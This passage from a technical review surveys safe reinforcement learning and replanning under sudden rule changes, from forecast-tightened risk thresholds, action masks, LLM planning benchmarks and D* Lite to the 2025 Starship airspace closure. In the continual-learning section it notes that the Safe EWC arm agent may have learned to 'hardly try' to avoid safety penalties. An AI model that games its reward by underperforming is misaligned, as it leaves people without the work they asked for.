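*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, also by Tomashevskiy (2026), examines the second adjustment in more detail. It compares the size of a predicted change in traffic with the size of change the agent can handle:

ρ = predicted change / change the agent can recover from

The denominator is based on changes during training after which the agent quickly returned to a low violation rate. It is a cautious value from the range of those changes' sizes. If that value is 2 and the forecast change is 3, then ρ is 1.5.

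The agent may take an action only if its predicted risk is no higher than a threshold τ, where

τ = τ₀ − λ max(0, ρ − 1)

With τ₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, a ratio of 1.5 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. If the forecast is right, the agent therefore becomes more cautious before the change.

Tomashevskiy tested two uses of this ratio on the same merging task. One reduces the reward for risky actions during learning, and the other blocks actions above the threshold. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation, averaged over ten random seeds.

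| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Reduces reward | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Blocks actions | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Both | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Traffic conditions changed with probability 0.5 at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after a change contained about 500 further changes. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that these windows can include other changes. Readers could take the column headings to mean that the test followed the car's recovery from one change, but the first column is close to an average over the whole run and is little help in judging how quickly the car recovered.

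Blocking risky actions clearly reduced violations, but the paper does not report how well the car performed its task, so it is unclear whether blocking made it perform worse. It is also unclear how much the forecast helped, because every version with a safety mechanism used it, and none blocked risky actions based on present conditions alone.

### Separating prediction from reaction

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) comes closest to testing that question. In its version of the merging task, traffic conditions can change between episodes but not during one. The agent infers the current conditions from its first few observations in each episode. It also forecasts conditions in later episodes and uses its past forecasting errors to set a calibrated margin around each forecast. It then accepts only actions that look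 safe under the worst conditions within that margin.

The table compares versions of the method when conditions had a 70% chance of staying the same from one episode to the next. The figures combine results for two learning algorithms.

| Safety method | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint set from inferred conditions | 2.74% | 10.91 |
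| Forecast added, without the margin | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Forecast with the margin | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Reacting to the inferred conditions reduced the collision rate by 4 percentage points compared with a fixed constraint. Adding a forecast reduced it by only another 0.7 points. The margin then removed about nine-tenths of the remaining collisions. Tomashevskiy gives no measure of uncertainty for these rates, and the main benchmark used only three random seeds, so the small gain from the forecast may be partly due to chance.

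The gain may come from broader preparation rather than foresight. In the published algorithm, the safety check for k steps ahead uses the forecast for k episodes ahead, although conditions cannot change until the current episode ends. Until then, the inferred conditions should be the better guide. The forecast and its margin more likely help by making the agent prepare for a wider range of conditions, much as a reserve-keeping agent prepares for every change on its list.

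The full method did well across a range of settings. As conditions changed more often, the collision rate without it rose from about 5.5% to 19% for one learning algorithm and 17% for the other. With it, the rate stayed below 1% in all ten combinations of algorithm and frequency of change. It also reduced collisions by about 90% or more on most of the other road layouts tested. (The paper's summary appears to swap the merging and highway results, since its highway figures match the merging averages.)

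### Breaking an old rule after a change

An agent that has learned to obey a rule may start breaking it when something else changes. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues studied this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), using simulated robots whose safety rules stayed the same.

In one test, a running robot called the half-cheetah had to stay below 3.2 metres per second. Every million steps it lost a leg or had one repaired, so it had to learn to run again. In another, a robot arm had to turn off a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug in its way. It then repeated all three tasks. The researchers assumed the agent knew when each change happened.

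The experiments tested for catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill when it learns something new. A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues' Safe EWC also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. Depending on the task, the cost is either 1 for each step above the speed limit or the tilt of the mug in degrees.

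The table shows five of the eight methods. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, while CPO and CPPO-PID are designed to satisfy safety constraints. Forgetting is the share of an agent's gains from learning a task that it has lost when it returns to that task.

| Method | Cheetah, forgetting | Cheetah, safety cost | Arm, success rate | Arm, safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
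| PPO with EWC | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

No method did well on everything. EWC alone did little for safety, since it preserves whatever the agent has learned, including unsafe habits. CPO kept costs low on the cheetah but forgot more than half of what it had gained. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and the least forgetting of these five on the cheetah, but it succeeded in only 14% of attempts with the arm. Each step with a mug lying flat adds 90 to the cost, which becomes a penalty of 450, so the agent may have learned that it was better to hardly try. The arm's costs also varied greatly between runs and tasks, often by more than their average, so differences between methods are uncertain.

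With every method, violations tended to rise at the start of a new task, although the rule had not changed. CPO tipped the mug more often when the arm switched from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, despite having met that task before. The movements CPO had learned for keeping the mug upright in one task may not have carried over to another.

Coursey and colleagues also tried letting the network change more freely where its past behaviour had been unsafe. This made unsafe behaviour easier to forget but did not teach the agent what to do instead. On the cheetah, the safety cost was 6,294, almost the same as with ordinary EWC.

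These results mean that a change in wind or payload could make a drone break an airspace rule it had previously obeyed. A designer who relies on a learned policy for compliance would have to retest the policy after such changes, even if the rules stayed the same.

### Blocking forbidden actions

The alternative is to keep the rule outside the learned policy, in software that removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Khandelwal, Biswas and Sheth (2026) demonstrate such a system in *LiveSpec*. An operator can edit its rules through a web page while the agent is running.

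At every step, LiveSpec works out which actions each active constraint forbids in the current state. It combines the results into an action mask, a list that marks every action as allowed or banned. For example, if a warehouse robot can move in four directions but there is a closed corridor to the north and a locked area to the east, the mask allows only south and west.

The policy also receives the list of active constraints. It is trained on randomly chosen sets of constraints so that it can handle different combinations without retraining. If the agent reaches the same state three times, LiveSpec treats the policy as stuck and switches to a search algorithm, A*, for the rest of the run. The search uses the same mask, so it is also limited to permitted actions.

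Over 75 trials, applying an edit and taking one step averaged 0.55 milliseconds, so the agent never has to wait for retraining before it obeys a new rule. The agent is certain to comply on its next step as long as the software correctly translates the rule into banned actions and the agent still has at least one permitted action.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested LiveSpec in a warehouse, Blocks World (where an agent rearranges stacks of blocks), and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes). The table gives the number of steps in each run.

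| World | No constraints | Constraint that requires a detour | Constraint that blocks the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 36 | 38 | 200, unsolved |
| Blocks World | 3 | 4 | 18, unsolved |
| Sokoban | 8 | 15 | 32, unsolved |

In the warehouse, the policy got stuck after 8 to 10 steps, and the search finished the delivery. Without the search, the policy failed under both kinds of constraint. It could obey the mask but not find another route.

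A mask checks only the next action, so it would not have stopped the drone in the corridor example from getting stranded. Sokoban has similar traps, because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A permitted push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

LiveSpec's test runs do not show how often this happens after a sudden change. In the detour demonstration, the presenter resets the world before adding the constraint, so the agent starts with the new rule in place. A harder test would add the constraint at many different points during a run and count how often the agent could still finish.

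Like any strict ban, the mask can also leave the agent with no permitted action, for example when a no-fly zone takes effect around a drone.

### Language models that discover constraints by proposing plans

Language-model agents can receive a new rule as an ordinary sentence, but they still have to remember it and find a plan that satisfies it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. The tasks have hidden constraints about the home, which may not contain an iron, and about the user, who may dislike tools that produce a lot of heat.

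The model writes a plan, and other language models judge which constraints the plan breaks. A simulated user then tells the model about those constraints, and the model tries again. If a plan breaks constraints of both kinds, the user reveals only the household ones at first. The attempt ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when two turns in a row reveal nothing new, or after 20 turns.

A final plan counts as a success only if it breaks no constraints and scores at least 4 out of 5 on measures of quality, such as safety and whether it would achieve the goal. The table gives results for tasks that average about 41 constraints. The last column counts violations of constraints the user had already revealed.

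| Model | Successes | Final plan broke no constraints | Repeated violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 89.6% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 61.9% | 85.3% | 0.64 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 43.3% | 90.2% | 0.46 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 42.4% | 67.8% | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 35.5% | 77.0% | 1.36 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 34.5% | 91.2% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.3% | 83.7% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.9% | 80.1% | 0.80 |
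| Qwen3-14B | 17.3% | 73.6% | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.4% | 82.4% | 0.86 |

Most failed plans followed the rules but weren't good enough. Gemini-3.1-Pro ended with a permitted plan in 91% of tasks, but that plan was also good enough in only 35% of tasks. Success rates depend heavily on the quality threshold. If a score of 3 were enough, Gemini-3.1-Pro would succeed in 69% of tasks and GPT-5 in 85%. Newer models may do better than those in the table.

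Liu and colleagues created three versions of each task, averaging about 21, 41 and 80 constraints. As the number of constraints rose, the success rate and the share of permitted plans both fell. This comparison does not measure replanning alone, because a task with 80 constraints would be harder even if the model knew them all from the start.

Forgetting constraints explains only part of the models' difficulty in finding a plan that works. When the researchers gave four models a list of all the revealed constraints at every turn, the share of permitted plans typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four.

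Feedback on quality sometimes made compliance worse. Models received feedback on plans that were permitted but not good enough, and could then revise them. Success rates rose by around 10 points, but the share of permitted plans fell by roughly 40 points for two open models and 20 for two proprietary ones. While fixing one problem, the models often broke constraints they had previously satisfied. An agent therefore needs to check any revised plan against all the current rules.

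The most successful models also uncovered the most hidden constraints. GPT-5 triggered about 4.5 new ones per turn and Gemini-3.1-Pro about 3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the better models proposed more varied plans. Triggering a constraint is harmless when a plan is only text, but if the agent carried out each plan before learning what was wrong with it, every discovery would be a real violation. AdaPlanBench therefore measures how well a model uses new information about rules, but a good score does not mean the model would break few rules in practice.

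### When conditions change for a language-model agent

The constraints in AdaPlanBench are hidden at first, but they do not change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on changes to the environment. Its software takes a successful run, identifies an assumption the run depended on, and changes the environment to make that assumption false. It then checks that the task can still be solved. The goal stays the same, and the agent has to discover the change for itself.

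Several language-model agents did substantially worse on the altered tasks. They often came across evidence of the change but did not work out its cause or revise their strategy. In these cases, they had the information they needed to replan but failed to compare it with their plan's assumptions. Training on altered tasks improved performance on new alterations and on the original tasks, so this weakness is at least partly correctable.

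*EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that makes this comparison explicit. It writes down rules about how its world works, tests them with experiments, and discards those that fail. In one run with an unannounced change, it concluded that a door would open if it held the blue key. This turned out to depend on whether the door was locked, so the agent dropped the rule within three decisions and later confirmed a more accurate one. On the development tasks, it performed at least as well in the last dozen episodes as it had before the change. It made 98 model calls per episode, while a version with a fixed model of the world made 178.

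These rules describe what actions do, not what the agent is allowed to do. Trying a key in a door is harmless, but testing a ban by breaking it is not, so an agent like EvoBelief would need to know which experiments are permitted.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests how fifteen open-weight models respond when the information for a task is explicitly corrected, which is closer to an announced rule change. The tasks are practical, such as processing a return under a shop's policy or fixing a software bug. The paper measures the correction's effect on task completion and resource use by comparing cases in which the agent's final obligations are the same. This avoids the problem in AdaPlanBench, where adding constraints also makes the task harder.

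## How fast and how often an agent should replan

A replanning agent follows its old plan until the new one is ready. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second, starts a new plan every ten seconds and needs five seconds to compute it. If a closure takes effect just after planning has begun, the first plan that allows for it is ready 15 seconds later, after the drone has flown another 375 metres. A fallback plan can keep the drone within the rules meanwhile, unless the closure blocks the fallback too. If nobody announces the closure, the delay also includes the time needed to detect it. A designer can shorten the delay by making planning faster or by choosing better moments to replan.

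### Repairing a route instead of rebuilding it

When one cell on a map closes, most distances stay the same, so a route planner that starts from scratch repeats most of its earlier work. Koenig and Likhachev (2002), in *Incremental A\**, introduced Lifelong Planning A* (LPA*) as an extension of A*, the standard search for shortest paths. Its first search is the same as that of A*, but later searches keep the distances that are still valid and correct only those that the change affects.

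LPA* measures distances from a fixed starting point, which is awkward for a robot that moves. Koenig and Likhachev's *D\* Lite* adapts LPA* by searching from the destination, which doesn't move. Suppose a clinic is in cell B5 of the grid below, and the drone can move up, down, left or right. The first search has filled in every cell's distance to the clinic.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
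| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The drone starts in B1 and flies to B2, and then B3 closes. For every cell, D* Lite stores a recorded distance and a lookahead value, which is one more than the smallest recorded distance among the neighbours. It needs to process only the cells whose two values differ, in order of each cell's smaller value.

| Order | Cell | Recorded distance | Lookahead value | New recorded distance |
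|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B3 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 2 | B2 | 3 | 5 | ∞ |
| 3 | B1 | 4 | 6 | ∞ |
| 4 | B2 | ∞ | 5 | 5 |

The drone now has a five-step route to the clinic, through A2, A3, A4 and B4. The search stops there and leaves B1 unfinished, since the drone doesn't need to go back. The algorithm also checks the neighbours of the changed cells, but A3, for example, keeps its value because it is still three steps from the clinic through A4.

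When a recorded distance is too low, the algorithm sets it to infinity before recording a new one. B1's old distance of 4 was for a path through B2. Without the reset, the algorithm could calculate B2's new distance from B1's outdated one, and then B1's new distance from B2's.

The repair changed three of the 15 cells, one of them twice. A new search outwards from the clinic would have had to settle at least 11 cells to reach B2. (Both algorithms also use an estimate of the remaining distance to search towards the drone first, which this example leaves out.)

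The saving depends on where the closure is. With the drone still in B1, closing B2 would change two distances, while closing B4, next to the clinic, would change four. D* Lite therefore suits a robot that discovers obstacles with its own sensors, since those obstacles are usually close to the robot. A closure announced by radio may be near the destination and affect much more of the map.

*Improved Fast Replanning for Robot Navigation in Unknown Terrain* (Koenig and Likhachev, 2002) reports that Focussed D*, an older algorithm with the same behaviour as D* Lite, is ten to a hundred times as fast as planning from scratch. According to *Fast Replanning*, a project page from Koenig's research group, IDM Lab, the winning car in the DARPA Urban Challenge and a Mars rover have used LPA* or D* Lite. But a planner that starts from scratch can also save time by replanning only when a closure lies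 on its current route, which is enough to remove the advantage of D* Lite on small grids.

### Reusing old values and search trees

D* Lite assumes that every move succeeds. When moves can fail, the planner has to solve an MDP, where a state's value depends on every state the agent might reach from it. *Solving Uncertain MDPs by Reusing State Information and Plans* (Hou, Yeoh and Son) uses this dependence to decide which old values to keep.

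One method divides the states into strongly connected components, groups in which the agent can get from any state to any other. If a transition or cost changes in one component, all values in that component may be wrong, and so may those in any component from which the agent can reach it. All other values are still correct. The method resets only the values that may be wrong and then runs an ordinary MDP algorithm. It needs no model of how the problem might change. In experiments, it was typically faster than replanning from scratch.

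The savings depend on what the state includes. If the state is only the drone's position, the drone can usually fly from any open cell to any other and back. All cells except the destination then form one component, and a closure anywhere resets them all. If the state also includes battery charge, which only falls during a flight, each state is its own component. A state ten steps from the closed zone with eight steps of charge keeps its value, because the drone cannot reach the zone.

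The method requires that, after the change, some policy is still certain to reach a goal from every state. A closure that strands the drone breaks this requirement, unless the designer treats stranding as an end to the flight with a large penalty, such as the 100 steps in the corridor example.

Tree search can also reuse earlier work. While the drone flies to its next waypoint, Dong and colleagues' planner keeps extending the part of its search tree that begins at that waypoint. When the drone arrives, this branch becomes the new tree. But the planner discards the tree if the drone is too far off course or if the forecast of wind or no-fly zones has changed. When a new no-fly zone appears, the planner therefore loses even the branches that go nowhere near it.

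### A storm front five minutes into a flight

Dong and colleagues tested this planner on a simulated medical delivery from Surrey to Squamish in British Columbia, a flight of about 78 km and 49 minutes. The plan made before take-off did not account for a storm. After 300 seconds, the drone received an updated forecast that a storm front was approaching. The front moved inland at 90 km/h, the same as the drone's airspeed, and the area behind it became a growing no-fly zone.

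In each replanning cycle, the planner searches for as long as the drone takes to reach its next waypoint. Consecutive published snapshots of the flight show a route close to the original at 197 seconds and a safe diversion at 382 seconds. The drone may therefore have followed its old plan for up to 82 seconds after the alert, or about 2 km at its airspeed. That delay was acceptable because the front was still some distance away, but it would have been too long for a zone that opened around the drone.

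When the storm blocked the original route, the expected energy left on arrival dropped because the planner at first searched for any safe way around. The planner recovered most of the loss within a few cycles. The drone stayed clear of the storm throughout and used somewhat more energy than originally planned.

The storm test shows that tree search could divert in time in one scenario, but not that it recovers faster than other planners. Dong and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimization and BIT*, which looks for the shortest path and ignores wind, only on the flight without a storm. There, BIT* finished in 102 seconds and tree search in 818, although the BIT* route would have left the drone with 75% of its energy instead of 81%. BIT* might also have found a diversion within one cycle in the storm.

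### Spending a limited number of updates

Some robots can't replan in every cycle because sensing and computing use energy. Musavi and colleagues study a robot that may update only B times in T steps. At each update, it observes where it is, estimates the current effects of its actions, and computes a new policy. Between updates, it follows that policy without observing its position and assumes each move had its most likely outcome.

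They bound how much reward the robot loses on each step compared with a robot that knows all the changes and always sees its position. If t is a step without an update, the loss is at most

R + α^⌊(T − t − 1)/m⌋ D + e + E_drift + E_state

As in the earlier bound for look-ahead, D is the expected time needed to reach the best state, and the effect of a different starting position shrinks by a factor of at least α every m steps. The terms have the following meanings:

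- R is the loss from the last update itself. It covers errors in the estimated transitions and the fact that the robot plans only a limited number of steps ahead. On a step with an update, it is the only term.
- α^⌊(T − t − 1)/m⌋ D allows for the old policy having been made for an earlier moment, with more time left. It is small early in a long run and rises to D on the last step, whether or not anything has changed.
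- e = 2εD + δ measures change since the last update. Here ε is the largest shift in transition probabilities, and δ is the largest change in how the immediate rewards of two actions compare. With D = 20, a shift of 0.05 adds 2.
- E_drift covers the effect of such changes on later rewards, and gives less weight to distant steps.
- E_state covers actions chosen for the wrong position.

The bound is too loose to limit the total loss in practice. In one of the simulations, a Mars rover crosses a 12-by-12 grid, so D is at least 22. If a random move replaces the commanded one 10% of the time, E_state alone is at least 19.8 on every step without an update, but the rover can lose at most 1.1 per step. The bound still helps show what increases the loss from waiting. In a related analysis, *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information* (Musavi and Ornik, 2026) finds that the main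 loss between updates grows in proportion to both the length of the interval and the rate of drift. Halving the drift would therefore allow an interval twice as long for the same contribution to the bound.

Musavi and colleagues combine the second, third and fourth terms into a score. They take the logarithm of one plus each term, so that no term dominates merely because of its scale, and add the results with chosen weights. The robot updates when the score reaches a threshold or when it has waited longer than the remaining steps divided by the remaining updates. The second rule ensures that the robot uses its whole budget. With six updates in 60 steps and the first at step 1, the second comes no later than step 11.

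In the rover simulations, the ground became slippery at different rates over time. The adaptive rule lost less reward than eight other schedules in all eight settings, each with 1,000 test runs. Compared with evenly spaced updates, it reduced the loss by 61% when the rover had two updates and conditions changed mostly in two bursts, but by only 8% with six updates and three short bursts. These results favour the rule somewhat, because the researchers chose which terms to include separately for each setting, using other runs. The simulator also gave the rover the correct transition probabilities at every update.

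The rule lost less reward than three schedules based on the size of the change, even though it made a smaller share of its updates during periods of rapid change (46% compared with 64%, not counting the first update). An update helps little if the new plan would choose the same actions.

Musavi and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor indoors, with simulated gusts disturbing its controller. Each of the nine schedules had six updates in 60 steps. The table shows five of them, with the reported averages converted to totals over 15 layouts.

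| Schedule | Goals reached, no obstacles | Goals reached, sparse | Goals reached, dense | Collisions, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 14 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| Change threshold | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Evenly spaced | 14 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Random | 13 | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| All at the start | 13 | 9 | 6 | 19 |

Timing hardly mattered without obstacles, because an old plan still led to the goal. Among dense obstacles, the agent reached three more goals with the adaptive schedule than with even spacing, but only one more than with the simple change threshold. With 15 layouts, that last difference could easily be due to chance.

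All of this assumes that the robot knows the reward function in advance and a limit on how much its transitions can change at each step. A sudden closure violates both assumptions. If the limit were loose enough to allow a closure at any moment, the score could exceed the same threshold on every step. The robot would then use all its updates at the start, which was the worst schedule in seven of the eight simulated settings. For announced closures, a designer could instead reserve some updates and have the robot use one when a message arrives.

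### Fixed intervals, random times and triggers

Comparing a trigger with a fixed interval is difficult because a trigger that fires more often also uses more computation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the extra computation in *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*. In their simulation, a round pusher has 35 steps to slide a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner uses a learned model to score 32 possible action sequences, then samples a second batch near the best five.

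The table gives the average number of tasks completed out of 64, over ten separately trained models. Computation is per step, relative to the first row.

| Replans | Sequences per round | Search rounds | Computation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 32 | 2 | 1 | 33.7 |
| Every four steps | 32 | 2 | ¼ | 16.8 |
| Every four steps | 128 | 2 | 1 | 23.5 |
| Every four steps | 32 | 8 | 1 | 34.2 |

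Replanning every step completed twice as many tasks as replanning every four steps. But running eight search rounds every four steps completed about as many tasks as replanning every step, with the same computation. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 5.5 fewer tasks to 6.7 more, so the two may not be equal. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and they did not try eight rounds on every step, which might have done better.

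Frequent replanning helped mainly because each new plan gave the planner another search and let it look further ahead, rather than because it corrected the model's errors. When the planner used the simulator itself to predict the results of its actions, it still completed 60 tasks if it replanned on every step and 42 if it replanned every four steps.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues then tested four triggers for replanning. The agent replanned when the observed positions differed from the plan's predictions, when the three networks in the learned model disagreed, when the model predicted a change in contact with the block, or when the pusher had moved into or out of contact range. With each trigger, the agent also replanned at least every six steps. At the settings chosen in advance, no trigger clearly increased the number of tasks completed compared with replanning at random times at the same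 average rate. At more sensitive settings, some did. With the prediction-error trigger at a middle threshold, the agent completed 27.1 tasks, against 22.2 with random timing.

A further control explains most of that advantage. The researchers gave each task the replanning times that the same trigger had produced on a different task, so the agent replanned just as often at each stage, but not in response to what was happening. With times taken from the prediction-error trigger, it again completed 27.1 tasks. None of the 13 trigger versions completed clearly more tasks than this control, and the intervals excluded an advantage of more than 3.8 tasks. The triggers probably did better than random timing because they replanned more in the first ten steps, when most successes occurred.

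Borrowed replanning times work here because the tasks are alike and nothing unexpected happens in them. A closure can come at any point in a flight, so one drone's replanning times would be of little use to another. The study is therefore weak evidence against replanning when a closure is announced, but it does show that beating random timing doesn't prove a trigger responds to the right events.

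In another test, the block slid further after each push than it had during training. With the smallest change, it coasted 7.9 pixels instead of 4.6, and the agent that replanned every step completed 23.0 tasks instead of 33.7. With the next three changes, the number of completed tasks fell to 11.3, 5.0 and 4.0. The planner that used the simulator still completed between 44 and 56, so most of the loss came from the outdated model. The prediction-error trigger fired on 21% to 56% of the steps where it could, compared with 10% under the training conditions, but each new plan relied on the same wrong model. Frequent replanning helps after a change only if the agent also has the new rule or a corrected model.

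### When to interrupt a language-model agent

Replanning takes a lot of computation when an agent has to query a language model for every new plan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tests such an agent in a simulated kitchen, where it works with a partner whose activity can change without notice. The agent chooses multi-step skills, such as chopping or washing, and should do whatever the partner is not doing.

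A small statistical model estimates the partner's current skill from its movements. If the partner does something unlikely under that estimate, the agent may interrupt its own skill and ask the language model for a new one. The agent runs this test before updating its estimate, because the action might look likely under the updated estimate and the agent would then miss the change. To avoid reacting to noise, the agent interrupts only if the old estimate was confident and had been stable for a while, and if the agent has not replanned very recently.

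The table compares four triggers in the open kitchen, with partners that prefer plating and washing and with partners that prefer chopping and cooking.

| The agent replans when | Reward, plating partners | Replans per episode | Reward, cooking partners | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner contradicts the estimate | 1,533 | 2.0 | 337 | 1.8 |
| Ten steps have passed | 1,490 | 43 | 515 | 15 |
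| The partner finishes a skill or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 | 304 | 50 |
| A second language model advises it | 1,480 | 119 | 403 | 34 |

With the plating partners, two replans per episode earned about as much as 43 or more. The differences in reward are small compared with the variation between runs, whose standard deviation was 410 for the selective agent. Across all nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, that agent replanned between 0.3 and 9.3 times per episode. It had the highest reward in only three of them, and with the cooking partners, replanning every ten steps earned half as much again. (The counts appear to cover only interruptions, since an agent must also choose a new skill whenever it finishes one.)

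Goel and colleagues also compared the agent with ProAgent, an earlier language-model planner that does not revise its estimate of the partner in this way. In the open kitchen, the two identified the partner's skill correctly 79% and 78% of the time. But even when ProAgent identified the skill correctly, it chose or continued an unsuitable skill of its own in 41% of its decisions, compared with 20% for the agent that could interrupt itself. An agent could therefore recognize a change and still fail to act on it. The language-model agents in Singh and colleagues' altered environments had a similar weakness.

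Missing a closure can lead to a violation, whereas missing a partner's change of task only loses the agent points. An announced closure is easier to handle in one respect, because the agent can react to the message instead of having to infer the change. It can test its remaining plan against the new rule and replan only if the plan fails. A plan that avoids a reopened zone would still pass this test, so the agent also has to replan when a restriction ends, or at occasional fixed intervals.

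## What happened when real airspace closed without warning

On the evening of 16 January 2025, Starship, a 400-foot test rocket built by SpaceX, broke up in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, then closed airspace where the pieces might fall. Airline crews over the Caribbean faced the same problem as the drone, on a much larger scale. Pilots and controllers replanned by radio, so the event does not test a planning algorithm, but it shows some effects of a sudden closure that the simulations leave out.

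### Eighty-six minutes over the Caribbean

The rocket lifted off from Texas at 5:37 p.m. Eastern time, and SpaceX lost contact with its upper stage just over eight minutes later. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, gives the fullest account of what followed, based on flight-tracking data, recordings of controllers and agency documents. The Wall Street Journal also reviewed internal FAA documents for an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

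According to those documents, the FAA activated the no-fly zones four minutes after data from Starship began to cut out. SpaceX confirmed the break-up 15 minutes after that. The FAA requires launch companies to report a failure quickly through an official hotline, but the documents say SpaceX did not do so immediately. Controllers in Miami first heard of the explosion from pilots who could see the debris.

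The main zone stretched hundreds of miles, roughly from the Bahamas to just east of St Martin. At least 11 planes were inside it when the rocket exploded, and all had left within 15 minutes. ProPublica also found that controllers helped at least 20 other pilots change course, according to Astronomy's *FAA warns ‘catastrophic’ spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft* (2026). The true numbers may be higher. ProPublica left out planes that had just crossed the zone or flew parallel to it, and it may have missed other manoeuvres, according to its method note quoted by FlowingData, a data graphics website.

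The 11 planes could not have complied at the moment the zone took effect, and the FAA's procedures allow for this. According to the FAA's web page *Debris Response Areas*, controllers generally let an aircraft inside the zone continue if it is going to land at an airport underneath, tell other aircraft inside to leave quickly, and forbid aircraft outside to enter. Two flights a few kilometres apart and bound for the same airport can therefore receive opposite instructions.

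Aircraft outside the zone had more serious difficulties. The zone stayed active for 86 minutes, 71 of them after the planes inside had left, and some flights stayed in holding patterns until they ran low on fuel. "We haven't got enough fuel to wait," said the pilot of an Iberia flight from Madrid with 283 people on board. The controller warned him that crossing the zone would be at his own risk. He declared an emergency, crossed it and landed safely in San Juan, Puerto Rico.

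A private jet also declared a fuel emergency and crossed the zone, and a JetBlue crew had to choose between flying through a possible debris field and risking low fuel over water. The three flights carried about 450 people in total, and all landed safely. Holding keeps an aircraft out of the closed zone but, like hovering, is not a complete fallback plan. As in the corridor example, the crews' options depended on how much fuel they had left when the rule changed.

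Rerouting many aircraft at once created another danger. At least two planes flew too close to each other, and a controller had to intervene to prevent a collision. An FAA report from a New York facility described the controllers' extra workload as a "potential extreme safety risk". The proofs and most of the simulations in earlier sections involve one agent at a time, so they do not cover dozens of agents replanning into the same airspace.

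### SpaceX's denial

SpaceX called the Journal's report misleading. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Starship Debris Came Closer to Airplanes Than SpaceX Admits*, the company said, "No aircraft have been put at risk". It also said all debris had stayed inside areas prepared before the launch, and that controllers had routed aircraft around it.

Outsiders cannot check the claim about debris, because neither SpaceX nor the FAA has published where the pieces fell. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) describes a heavily redacted document that SpaceX gave the FAA two weeks after the break-up. According to the document, SpaceX used videos from cruise ships and a Club Med resort to help count and track the debris. The FAA refused to release information that would indicate where the debris landed.

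Accounts also differ on how long the debris took to fall. The internal documents say roughly 50 minutes, which would mean the closure lasted about half an hour longer than necessary. Iberia's spokeswoman likewise said the airline's flight crossed after all the debris had come down. But Shana Diez, a SpaceX executive, told an industry conference a few weeks later that the debris had taken "hours" to reach the ground. If she was right, the FAA reopened the airspace too early.

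Aircraft could have been at risk even if all the debris stayed inside the zone. The fuel emergencies and the near-collision resulted from the effort to keep planes away from the debris. A closure can prevent one danger and create others, which a drone would miss if it counted only violations.

### Zones drawn in advance

The FAA had drawn the January zones before the explosion, with the US Space Force helping to draw them using simulations of how debris would fall. Before a launch, the FAA closes an aircraft hazard area, sized so that the probability of hazardous debris hitting an aircraft is at most one in a million. It may also draw a debris response area beyond the hazard area and activate it only if something goes wrong.

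A debris response area specifies where a closure may happen, but not when or whether it will. An agent that keeps reserves needs this kind of information. A crew that knows the possible zones can check whether it has enough fuel to go around them or reach another airport.

But in January the pilots did not have the list. The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, complained that crews learned where debris might fall only after the explosion, when it was too late to plan for it. The prepared areas also included only US airspace with radar coverage, so aircraft could still fly through a pocket of foreign airspace where debris could fall.

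The FAA changed its procedure for the next launch, on 6 March, by sending pilots the coordinates of the possible zones an hour and 40 minutes before lift-off and extending the zones to cover the gap. Starship exploded again, and the FAA activated the zones less than two minutes later. At least five planes were inside, and they left within minutes. No crew reported a fuel emergency.

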